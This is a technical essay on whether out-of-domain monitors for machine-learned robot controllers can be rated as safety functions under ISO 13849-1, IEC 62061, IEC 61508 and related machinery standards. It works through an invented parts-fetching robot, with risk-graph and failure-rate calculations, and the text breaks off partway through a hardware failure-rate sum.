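# Out-of-domain monitors for learned robot controllers as safety functions under machinery standards

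## Out-of-domain monitors and the machinery safety standards

An out-of-domain monitor is a part of a robot that stops it, or brings it to some other safe condition, when its surroundings no longer match those it was designed and tested for. Engineers fit such monitors mainly to robots with machine-learned controllers, because nobody can tell from examining such a controller what it will do in conditions that its training left out. The monitor itself often relies on machine learning or statistics too. Machine builders have long-established standards for protective functions that rely on a control system, such as the circuit that cuts a motor when someone lifts a cover, under which each function is rated for how dependably it works. A learned monitor seems to be a function of this kind, but it is much less clear whether it can be rated.

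### Learned policies outside their training

A learned policy is a robot controller trained on data rather than programmed with written rules. Engineers commonly record many demonstrations of a task and adjust a neural network's parameters until its commands resemble the recorded ones. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a plain-language instruction and output movements. These models achieve the best results on many manipulation tasks, but according to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting their failures, they can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data.

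A learned controller is unpredictable on unfamiliar inputs because training fits the network's output to the examples and barely constrains it elsewhere. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers often assume that training, test and operating data all come from one distribution. Good test results predict performance in the factory only as far as that assumption holds.

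The assumption that inputs in operation resemble the training data can fail in several ways. A camera can go out of focus, its mounting can work loose, or there can be more fog than the designers allowed for. The training data may also have had gaps from the start because some situations were too dangerous or too expensive to record. Hodge and colleagues describe one common form of mismatch, covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the correct answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime pictures receives different pixels for a pallet at night, but the correct label is still "pallet".

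Makers therefore state an operational domain, the conditions of place, light, floor, objects, people and tasks in which the robot is meant to work. Vehicle standards call it the operational design domain. Safety claims apply only within it. However, the stated domain differs from the region that training covered. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may have seen too few pictures to learn it. The model may fail to learn a third sign simply because of how the developers tuned the training. The same gap occurs on a factory floor. A monitor that compares camera images with training data will treat a floor colour as unfamiliar if no training image shows it, even if the manual permits it. The monitor may also miss a thin film of oil, which the manual forbids,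 if the film is not visible in the camera images.

### Score, threshold, stop

The core of an out-of-domain monitor is a novelty detector. For each input x, the detector computes a score s(x) that is meant to rise as x becomes less like normal inputs. If s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm, which on a robot can trigger a stop. Below, "detector" means only the part that computes the score and compares it with τ, while "out-of-domain monitor" also includes the sensors and the reaction that the detector triggers.

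The threshold usually comes from data on normal operation. In its experiments, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scores each time step, adds up the scores over the run, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from normal runs. It uses 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real-world one. About one normal run in twenty will therefore trigger the alarm. With only ten runs, the 95th percentile lies at or just below the highest total, so a single odd run can shift it considerably. Because the procedure includes no dangerous situations, it sets roughly how often the detector will stop the robot unnecessarily but does not measure how often it will fail to stop the robot when it should.

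A simple statistical score is the Mahalanobis distance. Take a list of numbers describing each training image, work out their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ (how much the numbers vary, and vary together), and measure how far a new image's numbers x lie from the mean in units of that variation:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

One of the two detectors in *VLA-FAIL* measures how far the features in the policy's last layer deviate from the training data, and it needs no recordings of failures. It gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the training data vary little than to an equal deviation in a direction where they vary a lot. The arithmetic is simple, but the features are learned, so the detector still depends on a trained model.

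Other detectors learn the score itself. SAFE trains a predictor on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to estimate the risk that the current run will fail. It sets a threshold for each moment of the run using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that holds the false alarm rate to a chosen level as long as future runs resemble the calibration runs. That condition may not hold in the unfamiliar situations the monitor is meant to detect. *SAFECAST* (2026) shows that warnings can come late or not at all when the scene or the wording of instructions shifts after calibration. It adds altered scenes and instructions to training and calibration, which makes detection more reliable under such shifts. It is unclear how much this helps with shifts that nobody thought to include.

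*EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning in use, rejects novelty as what a detector should look for. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, which makes a stop a nuisance, and many failures happen in familiar scenes, when a grip slips or small control errors build up. The paper therefore scores detectors against whether each run succeeded or failed, regardless of how odd the scene looked. This is sensible for getting tasks done but not enough for safety, since a robot can complete its task and hurt someone on the way. The objection to novelty still applies to safety, because a novelty detector measures how unusual a scene is, which is different from how dangerous it is.

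### Risk reduction under ISO 12100

Machinery designers decide on protective stops as part of a larger procedure for assessing and reducing a machine's risks. ISO 12100, the basic machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out this procedure and defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The designer first defines the machine's limits: what it is for, where it moves, how long its parts last, and who may come near it. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether that risk needs reducing.

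If it does, the European Machinery Directive obliges designers to choose measures in a fixed order, with more effective kinds before less effective ones, according to Lundteigen's *Machine safety* (2026). Inherently safe design comes first. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 12100, defines it as removing a hazard, or lowering its risk, through the way the machine itself is built or runs, without adding guards or protective devices. A lighter arm or a lower top speed would qualify. For hazards that remain, the designer adds safeguards, which are either physical guards or protective devices such as a light curtain that halts the machine when someone breaks the beam. Warnings, instructions, training and personal protective equipment come last, to address any remaining risk.

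ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report numbered ISO/TR 22100-5, considers an automated vehicle that travels through a plant among people while an AI application picks its route and speed. Without AI, such a vehicle follows set routes, mostly separated from its surroundings, but with AI its movement varies within a set boundary, and nobody can predict where it will meet a person. Higher speeds, sudden changes of direction and passages with too little clearance increase the risk of collision. The remedies are conventional: sensors that detect bystanders and slow, divert or stop the vehicle, a detection field that adapts to its speed and position, and a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm. ISO concludes that the ISO 12100 method can fully address the risks that AI brings to machinery.

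That conclusion has two restrictions. The report covers only machines that act within specified limits, whereas an out-of-domain monitor is meant for situations where those limits no longer hold. The report also excludes AI in safety-related sensors and control parts, and a learned monitor would be such a part.

Functional safety applies at the second step, with the protective devices. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide, IEC (2004), defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. One example is a temperature sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it has no input to respond to.

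The guide's main example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and this function must reach safety integrity level 2. Every safety function needs a statement of what it does, which comes from the hazard analysis, and a statement of how certain it must be that it will do it, which comes from the risk assessment. Both apply to the whole chain of cover switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event, in this case a hand reaching a moving blade.

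### The standards and how they relate

| Standard | What it applies to | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | risk assessment and risk reduction, all machinery | none |
| ISO 13849-1 | safety-related parts of machine control systems | performance level, a to e |
| IEC 62061 | safety-related control systems of machines | safety integrity level, 1 to 3 |
| IEC 61508 | electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | safety integrity level, 1 to 4 |
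| ISO 10218 | industrial robots (part 1), robot applications and cells (part 2) | uses the ratings above |
| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | uses the ratings above |

IEC 61508 is the general standard and covers the whole life of a safety system, from first concept to disposal. Committees in particular industries base their own standards on it, and a manufacturer can apply it directly where no such standard exists. IEC 62061 is the version for machinery. ISO 13849-1, which many machine builders know better, derives from a 1996 European standard that predates IEC 61508. It ties the designer to five predefined architectures, while IEC 62061 leaves more freedom. The two otherwise overlap so much that, as Lundteigen notes, the manufacturer may pick either. Both base their ratings on the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, so a designer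 can translate one rating into the other.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current text of IEC 62061, excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. Sector standards usually rely on IEC 61508 for the detailed design of subsystems, according to IEC's guide. A camera feeding a neural network on a processor is a complex programmable subsystem, so a manufacturer who starts from IEC 62061 will probably need IEC 61508 to design it.

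The two product standards at the bottom of the table are type C, meaning that each sets detailed requirements for one kind of machine. ISO 12100 is type A and applies to all machinery, while ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 are type B and each cover one aspect of safety across many machines. Where a type-C standard differs from the others, it takes precedence. A committee for robots or trucks can judge which functions its machines need and how dependable each must be, but it can refer to the existing standards for how to build and check a dependable control circuit. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), published as ISO 3691-4, therefore lists ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218, has a clause on functional safety standards and an annex of safety functions. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy,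 reports that the 2025 robot standards assign a level to each function, whereas the earlier editions set one level for nearly all of them.

The 2010 editions of IEC 61508-1 and ISO 12100 still apply, but both are being revised. IEC closed the final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), on 13 November 2026. A further draft of the successor to ISO 12100, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 14 September.

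### A robot that fetches parts

The example used throughout is a wheeled robot with one arm, controlled by a learned policy, that fetches parts from shelves and carries them to workbenches in a factory where people walk. The robot and all its numbers are invented.

The robot's operational domain is a dry, level concrete floor, light between 200 and 1,000 lux, and a list of forty objects, each weighing at most 5 kg. The robot drives at up to 1.2 metres per second. A detector scores the image from its forward camera ten times a second. When the score crosses the threshold, the detector triggers a stop, in which the wheels and arm stop moving and the gripper keeps hold of its load. This is the safe state, the condition the machine enters when the safety function acts.

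The detector is meant to flag situations that the policy's training did not cover, such as an oil film that doubles the braking distance, glare from an open loading door, or an unlisted glass bottle on the shelf. Someone may be standing close by in any of these situations. Detecting people in a truck's path is a separate function, for which ISO 3691-4 has its own requirements and conventional devices exist.

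A stop triggered by an out-of-domain monitor resembles a protective stop, which ISO 3691-4 defines as a safety-related stop function that a protective device initiates. The question is whether it can count as a safety function with a rated level, and what that would take. If it counts, the manufacturer can rely on it in the risk assessment, perhaps to justify running at 1.2 metres per second near people instead of 0.6; otherwise, other measures must reduce the risk enough without it.

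## Safety function, diagnostic function or extra precaution

An out-of-domain monitor can have one of three roles in a robot's safety. As a safety function, it prevents injuries that nothing else on the robot would reliably prevent. As a diagnostic function, it finds faults in another part of the safety system, so that the robot can stop before the fault causes harm. As an extra precaution, it lowers the risk further on a robot that is safe enough without it. The camera, detector and stop can be identical in all three roles. The monitor's role depends on what else protects people, and that role determines how much the manufacturer has to prove.

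### Unusual inputs and hazardous events

IEC 61508-4, the part of IEC 61508 that contains its definitions, links a safety function to "a specific hazardous event" and defines a hazardous event as one that may result in harm. Both definitions appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety. For the example robot, hazardous events include the robot driving into a person and the gripper dropping a 5 kg part on someone's foot.

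An unusual input is not itself a hazardous event, because harm requires a chain of events: the surroundings change, the policy responds badly or the brakes grip less well, the robot moves where it should not, and someone is standing there. The October 2025 draft of the revised ISO 12100 puts surrounding conditions at the start of this chain, listing them, with damaged floor surfaces as an example, among the reasons why a machine may not perform its intended function. Its closest example of a hazardous event is movement beyond limits, restrictions or domains. A robot that drives out through the loading door onto a ramp would fit that example, but a position sensor would detect this more directly than a novelty score.

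One could object that many accepted safety functions also respond to something harmless. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide published by the German accident insurers, defines a safety function by a triggering event, a reaction and the dangerous part of the machine. In its main example, opening the safety door of a lathe, which injures nobody in itself, brings one of the machine's axes to a controlled stop. A trigger can therefore be merely a sign of danger, and "the input is unusual" could serve as one if the definition also named the event that the stop is meant to prevent.

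Opening a lathe door is a much better trigger than a high score from an out-of-domain monitor. A person can reach the moving axis only through a door, so every accident of that kind starts with a door opening. A high score is only evidence that the policy may err, because an unusual scene can be harmless. Collisions can also happen in familiar scenes.

Because "unusual" is vague, the rest of the definition is also hard to complete. Apfeld and colleagues ask how often the trigger will occur, how quickly the machine must reach its safe state, and what performance level the function needs. In their lathe example, the door opens six times an hour on average, and the axis must stop within 800 milliseconds. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Nobody can estimate these factors for unusual inputs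 in general. An oil film could lead to a crushed leg, where the dangerous part is the drive, and an unlisted glass bottle could lead to a cut hand, where the dangerous part is the gripper.

A designer who wants a rated function therefore has to name specific conditions and events. For example, the designer might specify that in automatic mode, when liquid covers the floor ahead, the drive slows to 0.6 metres per second within half a second so that the robot can stop before it hits anyone. A novelty detector is then one possible way to sense the liquid.

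### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 6 of TR 5469 classifies AI technology into usage levels by its position relative to the safety system. It combines these levels with a separate grouping based on how far existing safety standards can cover the technology.

| Usage level | Place of the AI technology | Example on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | the detector triggers the stop that protects people |
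| A2 | inside the safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example as diagnostics | the detector reports a blurred image from a rated camera |
| B1, B2 | only in the development of the safety-related system (B1 with automated decisions possible, B2 without) | a model helps engineers to choose test images for that camera |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | the detector slows the robot, so that a rated scanner has to stop it less often |
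| D | outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | the detector writes its scores to a log |

The boundary between A1 and A2 is less clear than it looks in the table. A diagnostic that stops the robot by itself when it finds a fault seems to make an automated decision, but diagnostics are the report's example of A2. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the evaluation can depend on whether the diagnostic is critical to keeping the system safe or only a minor contributor among many. The note gives no threshold, so the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on one.

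Another note places in level C any technique that clearly provides additional risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk", which describes an extra precaution. The manufacturer still has obligations, because the report calls for an appropriate set of requirements at level C when existing standards do not fully cover the technology. The report also allows learning during operation only at level D. A monitor that keeps adjusting its definition of "normal" to the factory around it to reduce false alarms therefore does not fit A1, A2 or C.

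The scheme is an example in a non-binding document. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to follow that document, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for part 1, describes that part as requirements. While TR 5469 was still a draft, researchers at the German accident insurers' safety institute objected in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. The same objection applies to the published levels, because an A1 monitor gets the same letter on a slow 20 kg robot as on a fast half-tonne truck. The letter shows the AI's place in the system, but only the risk assessment can show how much depends on the AI.

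### The example robot's monitor in each role

Suppose first that the robot has no scanner or other device to detect people. The policy steers around them, and the manufacturer relies on the monitor to stop the robot whenever conditions might make the policy fail to do so. The monitor is then a safety function at level A1. The manufacturer has to prove that the whole chain works, from the camera through the processor, score and threshold to the brakes. It must show that the monitor responds to each specified condition, how often it misses one, and that the robot stops in time. At 1.2 metres per second and ten scores a second, the robot travels 12 centimetres between scores.

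If this monitor stops detecting and gives no sign of the failure, the robot carries on as before while conditions are ordinary. The next time glare blinds the policy with someone in the aisle, nothing stops the robot. An injury may not happen for months, but the risk rises immediately to what it would be without the monitor. ISO's draft defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk, so this monitor fits the definition.

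In the diagnostic role, a rated camera system detects people and stops the robot, and the monitor scores the same images for signs of a camera fault. The manufacturer has to show which camera faults raise the score, what share of the dangerous faults these make up, and that the monitor reports them before anyone is likely to need the camera. A novelty detector will catch only some faults. An out-of-focus lens produces images unlike any in the training data, but an image frozen on an empty aisle looks normal.

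An out-of-domain monitor is also meant to do more than diagnosis covers. ISO's draft defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. Glare from an open door is external, so a monitor that reacts to it has not found a fault in the camera. Describing the monitor as a diagnostic for the learned policy would not help, because diagnostics count towards the rating of a safety-related part and the policy has no rating.

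If the diagnostic fails silently, nobody is harmed until the camera fails too. Suppose the camera develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these faults in time. Uncaught faults then occur once in ten million hours. Without the monitor, they occur ten times as often. But losing the monitor makes little difference if the camera's built-in tests already catch nearly all the same faults. The rating of a diagnostic therefore depends on how critical it is. IEC lists new requirements for diagnostic functions among the changes to part 2 in the next edition of IEC 61508, and a 2025 draft of part 4 adds definitions for them.

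As an extra precaution, the monitor slows the robot from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second in unfamiliar scenes, while a rated laser scanner stops it whenever someone comes too close. The manufacturer must prove that the scanner protects people at full speed in all foreseeable conditions, including those in which the monitor should have slowed the robot, but does not have to prove that the monitor detects unfamiliar scenes. The manufacturer must also show that the monitor cannot interfere with the scanner. The monitor may lower the speed but never raise it, and the scanner's stop must override any other command. If the monitor then fails silently, the robot loses some safety margin, but the risk stays tolerable.

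The failure does affect how often the scanner has to act, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of an indirect effect at level C. Apfeld and colleagues explain why the rate matters. Relays and contactors wear out with use, so more frequent stops shorten their life and can lower the performance level. The rate also matters in Category 2, an ISO 13849 architecture in which the control system regularly tests a single channel, because the simplified method for estimating the performance level may require at least a hundred tests for every demand. If people trip the scanner 6 times an hour with the monitor working and 24 times without it, the longest interval between tests that meets this requirement falls from 6 seconds to 1.5. The designer should use the figure of 24, because a rating based on 6 would depend on the monitor working.

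### The removal test

Manufacturers have an incentive to call every monitor an extra precaution, because they then don't have to prove a miss rate or reach a required level. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* similarly warns that any further narrowing of the term "safety component" in European AI law could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. Still, the category is worth keeping, because if every useful monitor needed a rating, manufacturers who could not obtain one would leave the monitor out, and their robots would be less safe.

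To test whether a monitor is labelled correctly, the designer can remove it from the risk assessment and estimate the risk of each hazardous event again. If the remaining risk is still tolerable, the monitor is an extra precaution. Otherwise, people depend on the monitor, and it has to meet the requirements for a safety function or for a diagnostic of a rated part. The standards do not set out the test in this form, but it follows from the level C note in TR 5469 and the definition of a safety function in ISO's draft, since both are based on what happens to the risk when the function fails.

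The designer must also remove everything that the monitor made possible, such as a higher speed. Suppose that the scanner triggers a stop when someone is within 1.0 metre, and that the robot takes t = 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at a = 1.5 m/s² on dry concrete. From speed v, it needs a distance of

s = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1.2 metres per second this comes to 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 metres, so the robot stops in time. On an oil film that doubles the braking distance, it needs 0.36 + 0.96 = 1.32 metres, and it hits a person standing at the edge of the field at about 0.7 metres per second. If the monitor has already slowed it to 0.6 metres per second, it needs only 0.42 metres, even on oil.

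The manufacturer of this robot could sincerely call the monitor an extra precaution, because a rated scanner stops the robot. But the scanner alone does not protect people when the floor is oily. Unless the remaining risk is tolerable for some other reason, the manufacturer has to get the monitor rated or make it unnecessary, either by lengthening the scanner's field to 1.4 metres or by lowering the top speed to 1.0 metre per second.

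Forbidding oily floors in the manual does little to help the manufacturer's case, because a spill in a factory is easy to foresee and, under ISO's draft, information for users cannot replace safe design or safeguards. A trouble-free pilot is also weak evidence. The draft warns designers against inferring a low risk from a lack of accidents, and a pilot with the monitor switched on shows even less about how the robot would perform without it.

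The test may also show that the remaining risk is only slightly too high. The draft of the new IEC 61508-1 excludes from its scope a single system that can achieve tolerable risk on its own with performance and integrity below safety integrity level 1, the lowest level. The standard does not apply to such a monitor, even though people still depend on it. Tolerability is a judgement, since ISO's draft defines it partly by society's current values, so two competent assessors can disagree about a borderline case.

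Removing the monitor on paper shows what happens when it does nothing, but the monitor can also cause harm by acting. A sudden stop in a busy aisle may cause a truck behind to run into the robot. The draft requires designers to check whether a new measure, including an extra precaution, adds hazards. It also requires them to consider whether users will have a reason to bypass a measure that slows production. If the threshold stops one normal run in twenty, a robot that makes 200 trips a day would stop needlessly about ten times a day, and somebody would probably switch the monitor off eventually. The robot would then remain tolerably safe only if the monitor was a true extra precaution, because switching off a safety function removes protection that people depend on.

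European law uses a similar criterion but covers more components. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The definition also includes any component intended to prevent or reduce such risks. A monitor could therefore pass the removal test and still legally count as a safety component because its manufacturer fitted it to protect people. The effect on robots is not yet clear. According to Social Europe, the same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

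## What a performance level or safety integrity level measures

An out-of-domain monitor that people depend on for safety normally needs a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL). The level limits how often the safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it could not act if needed. It also sets requirements for how engineers design, program and check the function. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that the frequency limit alone is not enough, because calculated failure frequencies leave out some kinds of failure, depend on uncertain data, and give engineers little guidance on writing the software.

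### The failure frequency bands

Performance levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) are both based on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13849-1 divides PFH into five performance levels, which correspond to the three SILs used for machinery.

| PL | PFH (per hour) | SIL | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
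| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

The last column assumes continuous running and describes an average over many machines, so a single PL d function is not expected to last 114 years. If a company ran 500 robots continuously, each with a function at the limit of PL d, the function would fail dangerously on about four of them every year. Such a failure can lead to harm the next time the function is needed, which is called a demand.

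### How ISO 13849-1 arrives at a level

The standard bases the estimate of the achieved level on the structure of the control system, the reliability of its parts, the faults its diagnostics find, and the precautions against one cause disabling several parts at once. It groups structures into five categories. A channel is a chain of parts, from sensor to output, that can carry out the function on its own. The highest levels in the table come from Lundteigen's summary of the standard.

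| Category | Structure | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|
| B | one channel, basic safety principles | b |
| 1 | one channel, well-tried components and principles | c |
| 2 | one channel, tested at suitable intervals | d |
| 3 | two channels, so that one fault does not disable the function | d |
| 4 | as 3, with extra protection against faults that accumulate | e |

The reliability of a channel's parts enters as the mean time to dangerous failure, MTTF_D. Failure rates in a chain add up, so a channel made of a sensor, a logic unit and an output device has

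1/MTTF_D = 1/MTTF_D,sensor + 1/MTTF_D,logic + 1/MTTF_D,output

A mean time to dangerous failure of 3 to 10 years counts as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high.

Lundteigen works through the example of a circular saw that loses power when someone opens its door. The channel has a proximity switch and a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts the motor's supply. If people open the door once a minute for 16 hours a day, the switch has an MTTF_D of 571 years and the contactor 57 years. The combined MTTF_D is 52 years, which is high. Diagnostics detect 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of the contactor's, so the average diagnostic coverage, weighted by failure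 rate, is 73.6%. Lundteigen calls this medium and accepts Category 2 for a function that needs PL d. However, 73.6% is low by the bands in the same text, and Category 2 with low coverage reaches only PL c.

A second channel helps less than one might expect, because a power surge or a hot cabinet can disable both. For two identical channels that each suffer λ undetected dangerous failures per hour, Lundteigen gives the formula

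PFH = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

where T is the time between inspections and β is the fraction of failures that strike both channels together. With λ = 10⁻⁶, yearly inspection (8,760 hours) and β = 5%, the first term is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ and the second 5 × 10⁻⁸. Shared causes therefore account for most of the remaining failures. This is why ISO 13849-1 makes designers work through a checklist of measures against common cause failure in Categories 2, 3 and 4.

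This applies to robots too, though with some caution. ISO notes that ISO 13849-1 is based mainly on stationary factory machines and that its committee did not consider whether mobile machinery has its own requirements.

### The level the robot's stop needs

The required performance level, PLr, comes from the risk assessment. In the version of the example robot that has no scanner, only the monitor's stop protects people when glare or oil makes the policy fail. For such cases, ISO 13849-1 offers a risk graph with three yes-or-no questions. PLr starts at PL a and goes up two levels if the injury would normally be irreversible, one level if people are exposed frequently or for long periods, and one level if they could hardly avoid the harm.

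A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second could crush someone's leg against a shelf, so the injury is serious. People use the aisles throughout the shift, so exposure is frequent. Together, these require at least PL d, or PL e if a person would have little chance of avoiding the harm.

A 2025 poster by Pilz, a manufacturer of safety controls, sets out how to decide whether people can avoid harm. The assessor grades five factors: the skill of the people using the machine, the speed of the dangerous part, the room to get away, how easily people recognise the hazard, and the complexity of the operation. If one factor gets the worst grade, or three get the middle grade, people are judged scarcely able to avoid harm. The robot gets two middle grades, one because passers-by are untrained and one because its speed is medium. If the other three factors are favourable, the required level stays at PL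 d. But someone who sees the robot coming will probably expect it to stop, so an assessor could reasonably decide that people would recognise the danger less than half the time. That would be a third middle grade and would raise the required level to PL e.

Pilz adds that a low probability of the hazardous event can reduce the required level by one. Suppose the robot meets, once every 100 hours, an out-of-domain condition that becomes dangerous unless the robot stops. That is too often to justify the reduction.

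The scoring system in IEC 62061 leads to a similar result. A broken leg scores 3 for severity. Exposure more than once an hour scores 5, a "possible" event scores 3, and a moderate chance of escape scores 3. These last three scores add up to 11, so the matrix requires SIL 2, or SIL 3 if the assessor thinks the collision could kill. ISO acknowledges that every method of estimating risk gives varying results because the criteria are subjective.

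Standards for particular machines leave designers less discretion over the required level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists default levels from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2: PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop and for limiting the robot to reduced speed, and PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer may choose a different level if a more comprehensive risk assessment supports it. Part 1 also defines a class of very weak robots that usually need only PL b, but a machine that can crush a leg would not belong in it.

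For driverless trucks, TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports a minimum of PL d for personnel detection and control of the braking system, and PL b for control of the parking brake. These figures come from the 2020 edition, which ISO replaced in 2023. TÜV Rheinland also notes that ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, whereas the older European standard only required the detection system to generate a signal that enabled the truck to stop. The assessment therefore has to include the brakes, and PL d is a reasonable target for the example's whole chain from camera to brakes.

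### Three kinds of failure

Whether the monitor can reach PL d depends on which of its failures the level covers. A random hardware failure is the breakdown of a physical part at an unpredictable time, such as a relay contact welding shut. The failure rate across thousands of relays is steady, though, and engineers use such rates to calculate the PFH. A December 2025 draft of the new ISO 13849-2 adds guidance on soft errors, in which radiation or electrical noise changes a bit in memory without damaging the chip. A detector keeps its learned parameters in memory, so soft errors that corrupt them would count toward its PFH.

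A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever its cause recurs. For example, if a programmer stored a threshold meant for a different camera model, every robot with that software would miss the same scenes from its first day, and replacing the camera would not help. The standards address such mistakes by requiring disciplined working methods, which become stricter at higher levels. According to Lundteigen, the aim is to keep the effect of systematic failures negligible, and the calculated failure frequency only partly covers them.

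A system has a functional insufficiency when it works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a road vehicle standard, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Insufficiencies include gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and limits in performance, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency stays harmless until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway.

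ISO 21448 does not apply to systems for which well-established checking methods already exist, such as airbags. For simpler machines, ISO 13849-1 can concentrate on failures for the same reason. Once a designer has chosen and fitted a suitable switch for a hinged cover, the switch responds whenever the cover opens unless it has failed. Lundteigen requires a suitable measuring principle to be chosen before any reliability calculation, because a perfectly reliable device that is unfit for its purpose will not be safe.

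### A miss by a healthy detector

A miss is a demand to which the detector does not respond. Suppose the camera photographs a thin film of oil and the computer calculates a score of 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot drives on. A technician who then tested the camera, processor and relays would find nothing wrong, so this miss is not a random hardware failure.

The detector's misses are systematic failures, even though a miss rate of 5% looks like a random failure because it is a stable probability. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability whose definition appears in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, does allow for random failures with a predictable probability per demand, but its examples are hardware that degrades and people who make errors because they are tired or inattentive. It contrasts these with systematic failures, which are certain to occur when particular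 conditions hold. The detector fits this description because the same image always gets the same score. Noise can push a borderline image to either side of the threshold, but that also happens in a camera with no fault. The scenes vary, and the 5% reflects how often the factory produces one that the detector cannot recognise.

Whether a detector's miss is a systematic failure or a functional insufficiency depends on why the detector missed. If somebody stored the wrong threshold, the miss is a systematic failure that a careful review could have prevented. But suppose engineers specify a detector that recognises at least 95% of oil films, build it without error, and measure exactly 95%. A miss is then a functional insufficiency, specifically one of performance, because a review would find no mistake unless it was the decision to accept 95%. ISO 21448 concedes that functional insufficiencies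 could be interpreted as systematic faults, but maintains that they need their own measures.

If the specification never mentioned oil, the miss can be classed as either a systematic failure or an insufficiency. Specification errors are a recognised source of systematic failures, and ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as an insufficiency. An assessor who works with machinery standards would probably class the omission as systematic, because those standards have no separate category for insufficiencies.

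The distinction matters because engineers can remove a wrong threshold completely and then reasonably leave it out of the calculation. Better data or another sensor can reduce a detector's misses, but some will remain, so somebody has to measure the rate and decide whether it is acceptable. ISO 21448 provides for this with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target, such as a long test run without hazardous behaviour. A robot manufacturer can borrow the approach, but meeting such a criterion is not enough by itself to claim a PL or SIL.

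The detector's insufficiency also can't hurt anyone unless the policy responds badly to the same situation. ISO 21448 uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for one that causes harm only in combination with others. Its example is a driving assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires one condition that makes the car steer wrongly, another that makes the camera overlook the driver's inattention, and an inattentive driver. The robot may have less protection, since a single patch of glare in the shared camera image could mislead both the policy and the detector.

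### Hardware failures and misses in the example

Suppose that, after allowance for diagnostics, the example robot's camera fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, its computer 3 × 10⁻⁷ times, and its stop circuit, including the brakes, 1 × 10⁻⁷ times. A failure of any one of them disables the stop, so the frequencies add up:

2 × 10⁻⁷ + 3 × 10⁻⁷ + 1 × 10⁻⁷ = 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

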